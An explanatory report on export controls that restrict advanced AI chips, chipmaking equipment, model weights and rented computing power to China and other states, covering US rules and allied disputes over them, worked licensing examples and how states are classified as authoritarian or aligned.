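# Restricting AI trade with authoritarian states and the disputes this causes among liberal allies

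## The restrictions, the technology and the states involved

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the hardware it runs on, from China and several other authoritarian states. These controls prohibit sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain foreign recipients without a government's permission. The Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023 with controls on the machines that make chips. All three governments state much the same aim, which is to keep sensitive technology from strengthening a hostile state.

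The governments disagree about who should decide on restrictions. On 30 November 2026 Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, said that the EU shared Washington's aim of stopping others from misusing advanced technology in ways that endanger either side. But he objected to the MATCH Act, a US bill that would press allies to copy American limits on chipmaking tools or face US curbs, and said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (*EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*, The Straits Times). Three days later the chair of the Senate Banking Committee cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

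In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, visited Washington partly to sign the Netherlands into Pax Silica, a US-led group of allied countries that coordinate their AI supply chains. On the same trip he told reporters that the Netherlands and the United States had common goals but warned against "cooperation by force", according to Reuters' *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. These speakers all have interests at stake. Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) describes ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, as Europe's most valuable company, and the bill could bar it from much of its Chinese business. Šefčovič's assurance that there is "no leakage" through the EU's own controls, reported in Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026), is best read as a negotiating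 position.

All of these are outbound restrictions, which limit what technology, computing power or AI models may leave a country or reach a foreign user. Inbound restrictions limit domestic use of AI systems that foreign firms make or run, such as a ban on a Chinese chatbot on civil servants' phones. Outbound rules respond to worries about what the other state could do with the technology, while inbound rules respond to worries about what the foreign supplier, or the government it answers to, could do to the people who use the product. A state can sensibly adopt either kind without the other, and evidence that one works is of little use in judging whether the other does.

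### What a government can restrict

An AI model comes at the end of a long chain of production, and a government can step in at five places along it.

The AI supply chain begins with the machines that make chips. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, are among the hardest to replace. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are still widely used, but makers of cutting-edge AI chips need the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) ones. In an early paper on AI export controls, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged chipmaking equipment the most effective place to apply them, because building it takes rare expertise and the firms that can do so are in a few democratic countries. CSET also warned that restricting chips before the machines gives the targeted country a reason to build chip factories while the equipment is still for sale.

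The next technology is chips, which include the processors that developers use to train and run models and the fast memory beside those processors. Chips are at least physical objects that have to cross a border.

Customers can also use chips without owning them through remote access, which means renting computing power from someone else's data centre, often in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and runs these controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that placed such rentals outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence when the customer is from China or another listed country and the amount of computing power is large, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License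 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. BIS first placed export controls on weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and models. The rule covered only certain closed weights, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Export controls cannot stop weights from spreading abroad once a developer has published them, as makers of open-weight models do. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* covers the decision in detail.

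Most users of the leading closed models don't hold the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse those requests. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the producing state can therefore withdraw access within days, regardless of alliances. Their example is from June 2026, when the US government required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person.

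Restrictions later in the AI supply chain take effect faster. Refusing to sell a lithography machine hurts the target country years later, when it lacks the chips the machine would have made, while refusing access to a running model hurts it the same day. Some inputs can hardly be controlled. CSET expected new rules on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and non-military datasets to fail, and the controls since 2022 have concentrated on hardware.

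### Who holds which step of the supply chain

No country makes an advanced AI chip by itself. The consulting firm Accenture estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross international borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its final customer. The figure appears in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that compares the export control laws of the states involved.

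The United States is strongest in design. It has Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI processors, and Applied Materials, a large maker of chipmaking tools. The Netherlands has ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines. Japan has the toolmaker Tokyo Electron and the chemical companies JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical. The Japan Times' *U.S. urges allies to squeeze China further on chip technology* (2024) listed both chemical companies among the leaders in photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats a wafer before printing. Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia. South Korea is strongest in memory chips, which Samsung and SK Hynix make.

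China has chip designers such as Huawei and a large manufacturer, SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI processors on DUV machines. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling China the more advanced EUV machines since 2019 and top-end DUV machines since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

A chokepoint is a production step with so few suppliers that their governments could cut off access to it, and the United States does not control all of them. If Washington bars Applied Materials from selling a machine to a Chinese factory while Tokyo Electron remains free to sell a comparable one, the factory switches suppliers. The American firm loses the sale, and China is delayed at most. CSIS cites an American official who said after the October 2022 controls that they would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined.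 Park (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, arguing from memory chips and chipmaking equipment that Washington cannot substantially slow China without the allies that produce them.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, roughly nine-tenths of the computing power behind frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is under American or Chinese control. So although the Dutch and Japanese governments can block access to steps in chipmaking that Washington cannot, they still have to rely on foreign developers for the most capable AI.

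### Licences, lists, end users and end uses

The basic instrument is the licence, a government's permission for a particular export to a particular recipient. A licence requirement does not ban exports outright, and its effect depends heavily on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it, while under a presumption of approval they grant it unless there is a reason to refuse. The US rules of October 2023 applied a presumption of approval to some semiconductor products that face foreign competition, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

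Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. If a factory in China orders a chipmaking machine from an American company, for example, whether the company needs a licence depends on which machine it is, which factory ordered it and what the factory will make with it.

Under list-based controls, a company exporting a machine first checks it against the US Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical characteristics. If the machine matches an entry, the company may need a licence to export it to its intended destination. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four entries for high-performance chips and related equipment and software, without waiting for other countries to do the same.

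Controls can also apply to the end user, whatever the machine's technical merits. The main American instrument for this is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. It includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, after trade negotiations with China (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

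A machine can need a licence because of its intended use, even if neither the machine nor the customer is on a control list. American end-use controls had previously concerned weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS extended them to the production of advanced chips in China, which it defined at the time as logic chips at or below 16 nanometres, working memory (DRAM) at or below 18 nanometres, and flash storage of 128 layers or more. CSIS describes a further control on services, under which American people and firms need a licence to support such production even when no American product is involved.

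Allied governments have more limited legal powers to control exports than the United States. CSIS found that they can generally add items to their national control lists, but the EU and its members have no end-user controls and must resort to sanctions law, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have end-user controls that are narrower than the US Entity List. No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims control over goods made abroad using American technology or software. CSIS reasons that, because allies can list chips and tools, gaps between their controls and Washington's also reflect how willing they are to act. China has been less hesitant about acquiring legal powers, passing at least five economic security laws since 2020 and issuing a regulation in October 2024 that includes its own counterpart to the Entity List.

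### From CoCom to Wassenaar to national controls

Western governments used to agree on these lists through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted an exception for a sensitive item needed the others' consent.

That arrangement lost its purpose when the Soviet Union fell. Its 17 members now wanted to ease Russia's access to the world market in high technology, and they opened talks on a successor in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. In December 1995 they agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Russia joined at the outset, but China has never been a member. Admitting China would require the consent of all 42 members, according to The Star's *Wassenaar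 Arrangement* (2026).

Wassenaar is less demanding of its members than CoCom was, and no member can veto another's sale. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI explains that members agree on common control lists by consensus, but the lists are politically rather than legally binding, and each state implements them through its own laws.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's design is close to useless for controls aimed at China. Its founding document rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. Members usually consider new items once a year, and CSIS estimates that adding one can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. Above all, decisions require consensus, which gives Russia a veto. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used that veto to keep several items off the lists, and SIPRI reports that a growing number of states, and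 the EU, responded by adopting their own controls on those items. Members still updated the lists in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), but controls on contested technology are adopted outside the arrangement.

States mostly impose these controls through national law. When the Netherlands put a licence requirement on advanced chipmaking equipment in June 2023, it relied on an article of the EU's export control regulation that lets member states act alone for reasons of public security. Japan used its 1949 foreign trade act to control 23 types of equipment. In September 2024 BIS introduced a framework for controls that like-minded states adopt in parallel, nicknamed "Wassenaar minus one" because it leaves out Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* treats this approach as an early step toward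 a new regime. A year later the European Commission added chipmaking and testing equipment, advanced computing circuits and quantum technology to the EU's common control list. Russia had blocked controls on these items in the multilateral regimes, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

National controls are quicker to impose than multilateral ones. But the allies no longer have a body like CoCom where they can agree on a list before one of them acts, so the United States asks each government separately to align its controls. In March 2024, according to people who spoke anonymously to the press, it was urging the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already owned, and it wanted Japanese companies to limit their exports of photoresist. The Japan Times reported resistance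 in some of the countries concerned.

### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. | CSIS |
| 2023 | Japan announces licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. | CSIS |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands issues a licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment. | CSIS |
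| 17 October 2023 | BIS extends its controls to more chips, more equipment and more countries. | Mondaq |
| 6 September 2024 | BIS introduces a framework for parallel controls with like-minded states. | CSIS |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds 140 companies to the Entity List and restricts high-bandwidth memory. | CSIS |
| 13 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule. | Mondaq |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. | Mondaq |
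| 8 September 2025 | The European Commission adds items that Russia had blocked to the EU control list. | WorldECR |
| 29 September 2025 | The US Affiliates Rule takes effect. | Swanson |
| 12 November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule until 10 November 2026. | Swanson |
| April 2026 | Members of the US Congress propose the MATCH Act. | Reuters |
| June 2026 | The United States requires licences for foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. | Woodward and Rogoyski |
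| June 2026 | The Netherlands joins Pax Silica. | Reuters |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS issues its rule on remote access and removes the AI Diffusion Rule. | Jones Day |
| 30 November 2026 | EU trade ministers discuss the MATCH Act with the US Trade Representative. | The Straits Times |
| 3 December 2026 | The MATCH Act and two other chip bills clear the last committee hurdle for inclusion in the US defence package. | Eastland |

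## How an export control on AI chips and computing power works

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to ship a rack of 72 Nvidia B200 processors to a data centre operator in Malaysia. Neither company is American and the rack will never enter the United States, but the server maker may still need a licence from BIS. To find out, it has to check what the item is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it, because passing one of these tests does not exempt it from the others.

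The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to advanced chips that foreign factories, including those in Taiwan, make with American technology. Such a chip remains under US control after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The server maker first looks up the chips on the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI processors come under entry 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. The main criterion is computing power, and a B200 is far above the threshold.

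The next step is to check the destination. Until November 2026, exporting advanced processors to roughly 40 countries required a licence, whoever the end user was, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS then added five more countries, including Malaysia. The rack going to Malaysia therefore needs a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. If it were going to Germany, the destination alone would not require one.

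The exporter would still have to trace who owns the German buyer. BIS requires a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts 22 of these, including China, Russia and Iran. Selling the rack to a Shanghai company's Munich subsidiary therefore requires a licence, just as selling it to Shanghai would. The exporter also checks the Entity List. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is set to end on 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and unless BIS extends the suspension, the exporter must then also look for half-owned affiliates of listed companies.

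Finally, the controls depend on how the chips will be used. A German-owned data centre in Germany can still be a problem if it will rent the chips' computing power to a Chinese company. BIS rewrote this part of the law in November 2026.

An exporter that needs a licence may have to meet detailed conditions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications for certain chips. One condition for sales to China is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that the order will not take foundry capacity away from American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

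### How BIS measures a chip

The measure behind the chip controls is total processing performance (TPP). It starts from the multiply-accumulate, a multiplication followed by an addition, which is the step that neural networks repeat more than any other. BIS counts each one as two operations and then multiplies by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip is processing:

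TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

Nvidia's H100 AI chip can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832, the figure National Law Review also uses. On 16-bit numbers the chip performs about half as many operations, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. If the formula left out bit length, the chip would score twice as high on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

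TPP only roughly measures how useful a chip is. It is based on the manufacturer's claimed peak performance, which real workloads seldom reach, and it leaves out the speed of the memory beside the processor, which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

Any numerical threshold also gives chip designers a commercial reason to build products that fall just below it and are as good as possible in every respect that BIS does not measure. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has fallen into the strictest category. A chip at 4,799 would be practically as useful to a Chinese customer as one at 4,800, but far easier to sell in China.

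Nvidia has more than once designed chips for China that fall below the control thresholds. The October 2022 controls applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia produced the A800, a version of its A100 with the same computing power but a connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security replaced connection speed with performance density, as Mondaq reports. This is total processing performance (TPP) divided by chip area, and using it also brings under the controls smaller chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below a lower threshold of 2,400.

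BIS anticipated some of this in its 2023 rules, which included a "gray zone" for chips that stay under the density threshold but defeat the rule's purpose. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping them, and BIS could restrict the chips later. This makes the threshold harder to exploit but leaves companies less sure of what they may sell. The November 2026 rule did not change the technical thresholds for chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

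### A machine built outside the United States

The Taiwanese rack came under US law because of how its chips were made. A chipmaking machine is a simpler example of the reasoning. Suppose a Japanese company assembles one in Japan, sells it for $10 million and wants to ship it to a chip factory in China.

US regulations would apply if the machine were American or passed through the United States. Neither is true, so the next step is the de minimis rule, which concerns American content. Ordinarily, a foreign product comes under US control if American content makes up at least 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to a sanctioned country, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. If the Japanese machine contains $2 million of American parts, their share is 20%, which is below the 25% threshold that generally applies to China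 but above the 10% threshold.

In December 2024 BIS removed the allowance for American content in some chipmaking equipment that customers will use to develop or produce advanced chips, so any American content makes those machines subject to US export controls.

Even if the company replaces every American part, the foreign direct product rule can still apply, because it depends on how the machine was made. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that US regulations define a direct product as "the immediate product (including processes and services)" made using a technology or software. The machine can qualify if the Japanese engineers worked from an American design or used American design software, or if the factory that built it depends on essential equipment of American origin.

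The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two versions of this rule for chipmaking machines. One covers a defined set of machines bound for China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers most remaining types of machine, but only if one of 16 specially marked organisations on the Entity List is involved in the transaction. Both can apply to a foreign-made machine merely because it contains an American chip. The bureau also told exporters to presume that chipmaking machines contain one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the new rules touch virtually every such machine in the world.

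That is a very large claim of jurisdiction, but US law can cover the Japanese machine without requiring a licence to export it. Whether the exporter needs one depends on the machine, the customer and the purpose. Some of the 2024 controls exempt companies with headquarters in allied countries. The rule lets Washington require a licence, waive the requirement for allies or threaten to impose it.

### Renting computing power

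The export rules did not originally cover customers who rent computing power without taking possession of a chip. BIS set out this position in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could apparently rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review links this to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand becoming some of the leading importers of advanced AI chips, but acknowledges that some of those chips probably went on to China.

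The response was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while BIS collects comments until January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order substituted it for "artificial intelligence". According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is unusual, and WilmerHale takes BIS's wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

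The central provision concerns data centres outside the United States. Anyone shipping advanced chips or servers to one needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Legally, "know" includes being aware that this is highly probable.

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 of those chips exceed the threshold. With newer hardware the number is much smaller, as these figures from National Law Review show:

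| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

For comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That figure counted chips shipped to a customer, while the new threshold of 12 million TPP counts computing power made available to Chinese and other covered companies. A single rack of B200s, at about 2.6 million TPP, is well below the new threshold, but the seller still needs a licence if the data centre that ordered it already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese developer.

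An operator also cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading customers over several sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are facilities networked to work as one pool, and a digital link is enough. BIS also counts indirect access. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing power counts as provided for the Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same applies if the Singaporean company supplies the Chinese one with models.

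BIS exempted one kind of work, commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. To qualify, the operator must use the computing power only for that purpose and file a report with BIS. Systems that incorporate generative models do not qualify, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. So although the rule concerns who can use the chips, on National Law Review's reading it does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia.

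The obligations continue after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator must get a licence even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. American chips inside foreign-made servers get no de minimis allowance. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. It has not explained what factors it will weigh, or what happens to an operator that applies on time but has no decision when the 90 days end.

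### The older headquarters test

Shipments to small data centres below the 12 million threshold may still need a licence. Since October 2023 BIS has required a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another covered country. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS argued that those words had always covered shipments to a third party's data centre if such an entity was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power.

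If a data centre with 400 H100s rents 300 of them to a Chinese-owned company, the rented chips come to about 4.7 million TPP, far below the new threshold. But the tenant uses three quarters of the capacity, so on BIS's reading the chips needed a licence, and would have needed one in 2024 as well. Holland & Knight report that BIS advised companies to disclose such violations voluntarily.

Many companies will object, and they have a reasonable case. Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. BIS can reply that its 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the rental service, whereas the 2023 control concerns the shipment of hardware on someone's behalf. That distinction is coherent, but it is hard to expect the industry to have drawn it unaided. According to WilmerHale, BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought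 it needed new powers over such rentals. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. A company that BIS penalised for rentals before November 2026 could cite all of this in its defence. Law firms that advise exporters and data centres have some interest in stressing these doubts, but the older opinions are on record.

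### New countries, chip designers and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing for each a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up somewhere else. Officials will consider how well each country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

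Exporters using the exemption for American-headquartered buyers must report every month what they shipped, including the product, quantity and total processing performance, and identify the parties and their parent companies. The exemption lets an American cloud company equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one for the same servers. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them, and recipients on a list of approved entities need none, according to Legal 500.

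The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face consequences, including restrictions on their exports to the United States and a lower standing in the American control system.

Another part of the rule deals with Chinese companies that design their own processors and order them from foreign foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. BIS requires foundries and chip-packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre processors. An earlier rule offered three ways to overcome this presumption, involving BIS-approved designers, BIS-approved packaging companies, and "authorised" designers that met set criteria (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

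The November rule narrows these options for designers located in, or owned from, countries where advanced chips already need a licence, including the five new ones. Such a designer must generally have approved or authorised status itself. If it has neither, the manufacturer needs a licence to ship the designer's controlled chips to any destination.

This provision affects chip designers well beyond China. Designers can qualify as authorised only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in certain country groups made up mostly of close US partners. Israel is not in those groups, and Holland & Knight expect Israeli designers of advanced chips to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

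The rule also deleted the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, from the regulations. This removed its country tiers, several exemptions, and the control-list entry for model weights. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without it, BIS would have little authority over a server built in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia.

### What a seller can check after the sale

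A seller can count the chips it delivers, but the new rule depends on what happens to them afterwards, most of which only the data centre's operator knows.

BIS expects the seller to get information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must also warn the buyer in writing that a later change of use may need a licence.

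Some of this is quite feasible. An operator knows how many chips it has and which accounts use them, so an honest one can calculate how much TPP it provides to Chinese-owned customers. The parent of a large listed company is usually easy to find. A seller can notice when an order is far too large for the buyer's declared business.

Other facts are much harder to establish. Someone can control a company through contracts or informal influence that don't appear in any share register. An operator can see that a customer is using 500 processors around the clock, but it generally can't see whom the customer is training a model for, even though the rule depends on it. The seller can no longer observe the chips once they are installed. It can ask for updated records, but it will learn of a change of use only if the operator reports it or someone else finds out.

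The presumption of knowledge is therefore effective against a data centre that refuses to answer, but much less effective against one that gives complete and plausible false answers. BIS has to rely on deterrence to prevent false answers, mainly by threatening to cut off future chips. This threat is much stronger for a large operator that needs every new generation of processors than for a company set up for a single purchase, which has almost nothing to lose.

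One proposed remedy, a bill before Congress called the Chip Security Act, would require chips to have built-in verification mechanisms, for instance to confirm their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes the mandate, calling such mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible. The association represents the companies that would have to build them, which gives it a reason to oppose the mandate, but its technical objection may still be right. Location checks could help against smuggling but would do little about rentals, because a customer in Shanghai could remotely use a chip that correctly reports its location in Malaysia.

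## Which states and companies count as authoritarian or aligned

Supporters of AI export controls often describe them as a way for democracies to keep a dangerous technology from autocracies. CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), a brief from a Washington security think tank, warns that authoritarian states are using technology to challenge liberal norms, and proposes a new export control regime of "techno-democracies". The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, uses some of the same language, naming "the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy" as foreign policy interests.

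Under the chip regulations, BIS looks at which of its country groups the buyer's country belongs to and where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, not at whether the buyer's country is a democracy. As a result, since November 2026 a seller has needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Brazilian university, but generally not to ship them to the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

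### Four criteria that are easy to confuse

A government might restrict sales to another country because of that country's form of government, its hostility, the risk that goods sold there will reach someone else, or its power over companies under its jurisdiction. All four reasons apply to China, which is probably why people fail to distinguish them, but often only some apply to other countries.

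V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, produces a standard measure of the form of government by surveying thousands of country experts. It sorts states into four categories. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its chief executive or its legislature. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free and fair. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections and the freedoms of speech and association that such elections need. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive. V-Dem's 2025 report classed China, Vietnam and the Gulf monarchies as closed autocracies and Russia as an electoral autocracy.

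A state is hostile if it acts against the security of the country imposing the restriction. A state can be authoritarian without being hostile. Vietnam, for example, is a one-party state on good terms with Washington.

Diversion occurs when goods sold to one buyer end up with another whom the seller could not legally supply. The risk depends on customs checks, brokers, ports and how willing a government is to enforce another country's rules, so a democracy with lax customs checks can pose a greater risk than an authoritarian state with strict ones.

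A government may be able to compel a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data, share technology or cut off a customer, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Democracies compel companies too. The US government, for example, made Anthropic restrict foreign access to its models in June 2026. The difference is whether the company can publicise the order and challenge it before a judge who is free to rule against the government.

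"Authoritarian-aligned" is most useful as a term for a state or company that an authoritarian government can direct or count on to cooperate, whatever the state's own form of government. On this definition, a company in a democracy can be authoritarian-aligned, and an authoritarian monarchy that sides with Washington against Beijing is not aligned with China.

### What the American lists measure

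Country Group A:1 consists of the Wassenaar Arrangement participants except Malta, Russia and Ukraine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The group mainly reflects which countries have adopted common control lists, which is relevant to the risk of diversion. Russia's absence has more to do with hostility than with diversion.

Group A:5 is more privileged, since exporters can send its members many sensitive goods, including some military items, under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes the group as generally reserved for close allies and partners. Membership therefore reflects alignment with the United States and some confidence in the member's own export controls. Members include Hungary, Türkiye and India, all of which V-Dem's 2025 report classed as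 electoral autocracies.

The headquarters test for chips depends on Group D:5, an arms-embargo list that BIS copies from the State Department. Alongside China and Russia, the list includes Haiti and Somalia, where the concern is armed violence rather than strategic rivalry. It does not include Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, though both are authoritarian. Cambodia left the group in February 2026 without having become a democracy. Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* reports that the removal followed a change of policy the White House announced the previous October.

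The United States may still approve sales to countries in D:5. Since revising its policy in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed qualifying sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming denial.

The chip controls also use two country groups that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew up for other purposes. BIS (2019) describes D:1 as a list of countries of national security concern, while D:4 covers missile technology. Several Gulf states needed chip licences because they were in D:4, which has no obvious connection with AI.

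The Commerce Department uses a separate category, "foreign adversary", mostly for inbound restrictions. Of the American categories, this one is based most directly on hostility. It covers foreign governments and persons that the department finds responsible for a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to US national security. The list it adopted in 2021 named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

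Another list, for federal purchasing, comes closer to being compulsory. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) describes a proposed ban on semiconductors from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The ban can extend to other firms that the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea own, control or are otherwise connected to. The phrase "connected to" is vague enough to cover a great many companies.

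### The country-neutral wording of EU law

The EU's basic export control law does not name adversaries. The 2021 dual-use regulation requires a licence to send an item on the common control list to any destination outside the Union, including the United States. Unlisted goods can also need a licence because of their intended use, such as in weapons of mass destruction or, for surveillance technology, in internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The Dutch rule on chipmaking equipment also names no country, although it mainly affects sales to China.

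European governments distinguish friendly countries from others when they grant permission to export. A standing EU authorisation lets exporters send most listed items to a few partners, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, without applying each time. National officials decide whether to allow exports to other countries.

This causes less diplomatic offence and allows officials to treat two customers in one country differently. But a company can't tell from the text whether its sale to China will go through, and an outsider can't easily check whether officials apply a consistent standard. The American lists, by contrast, are public, so anyone can see that they don't follow regime type.

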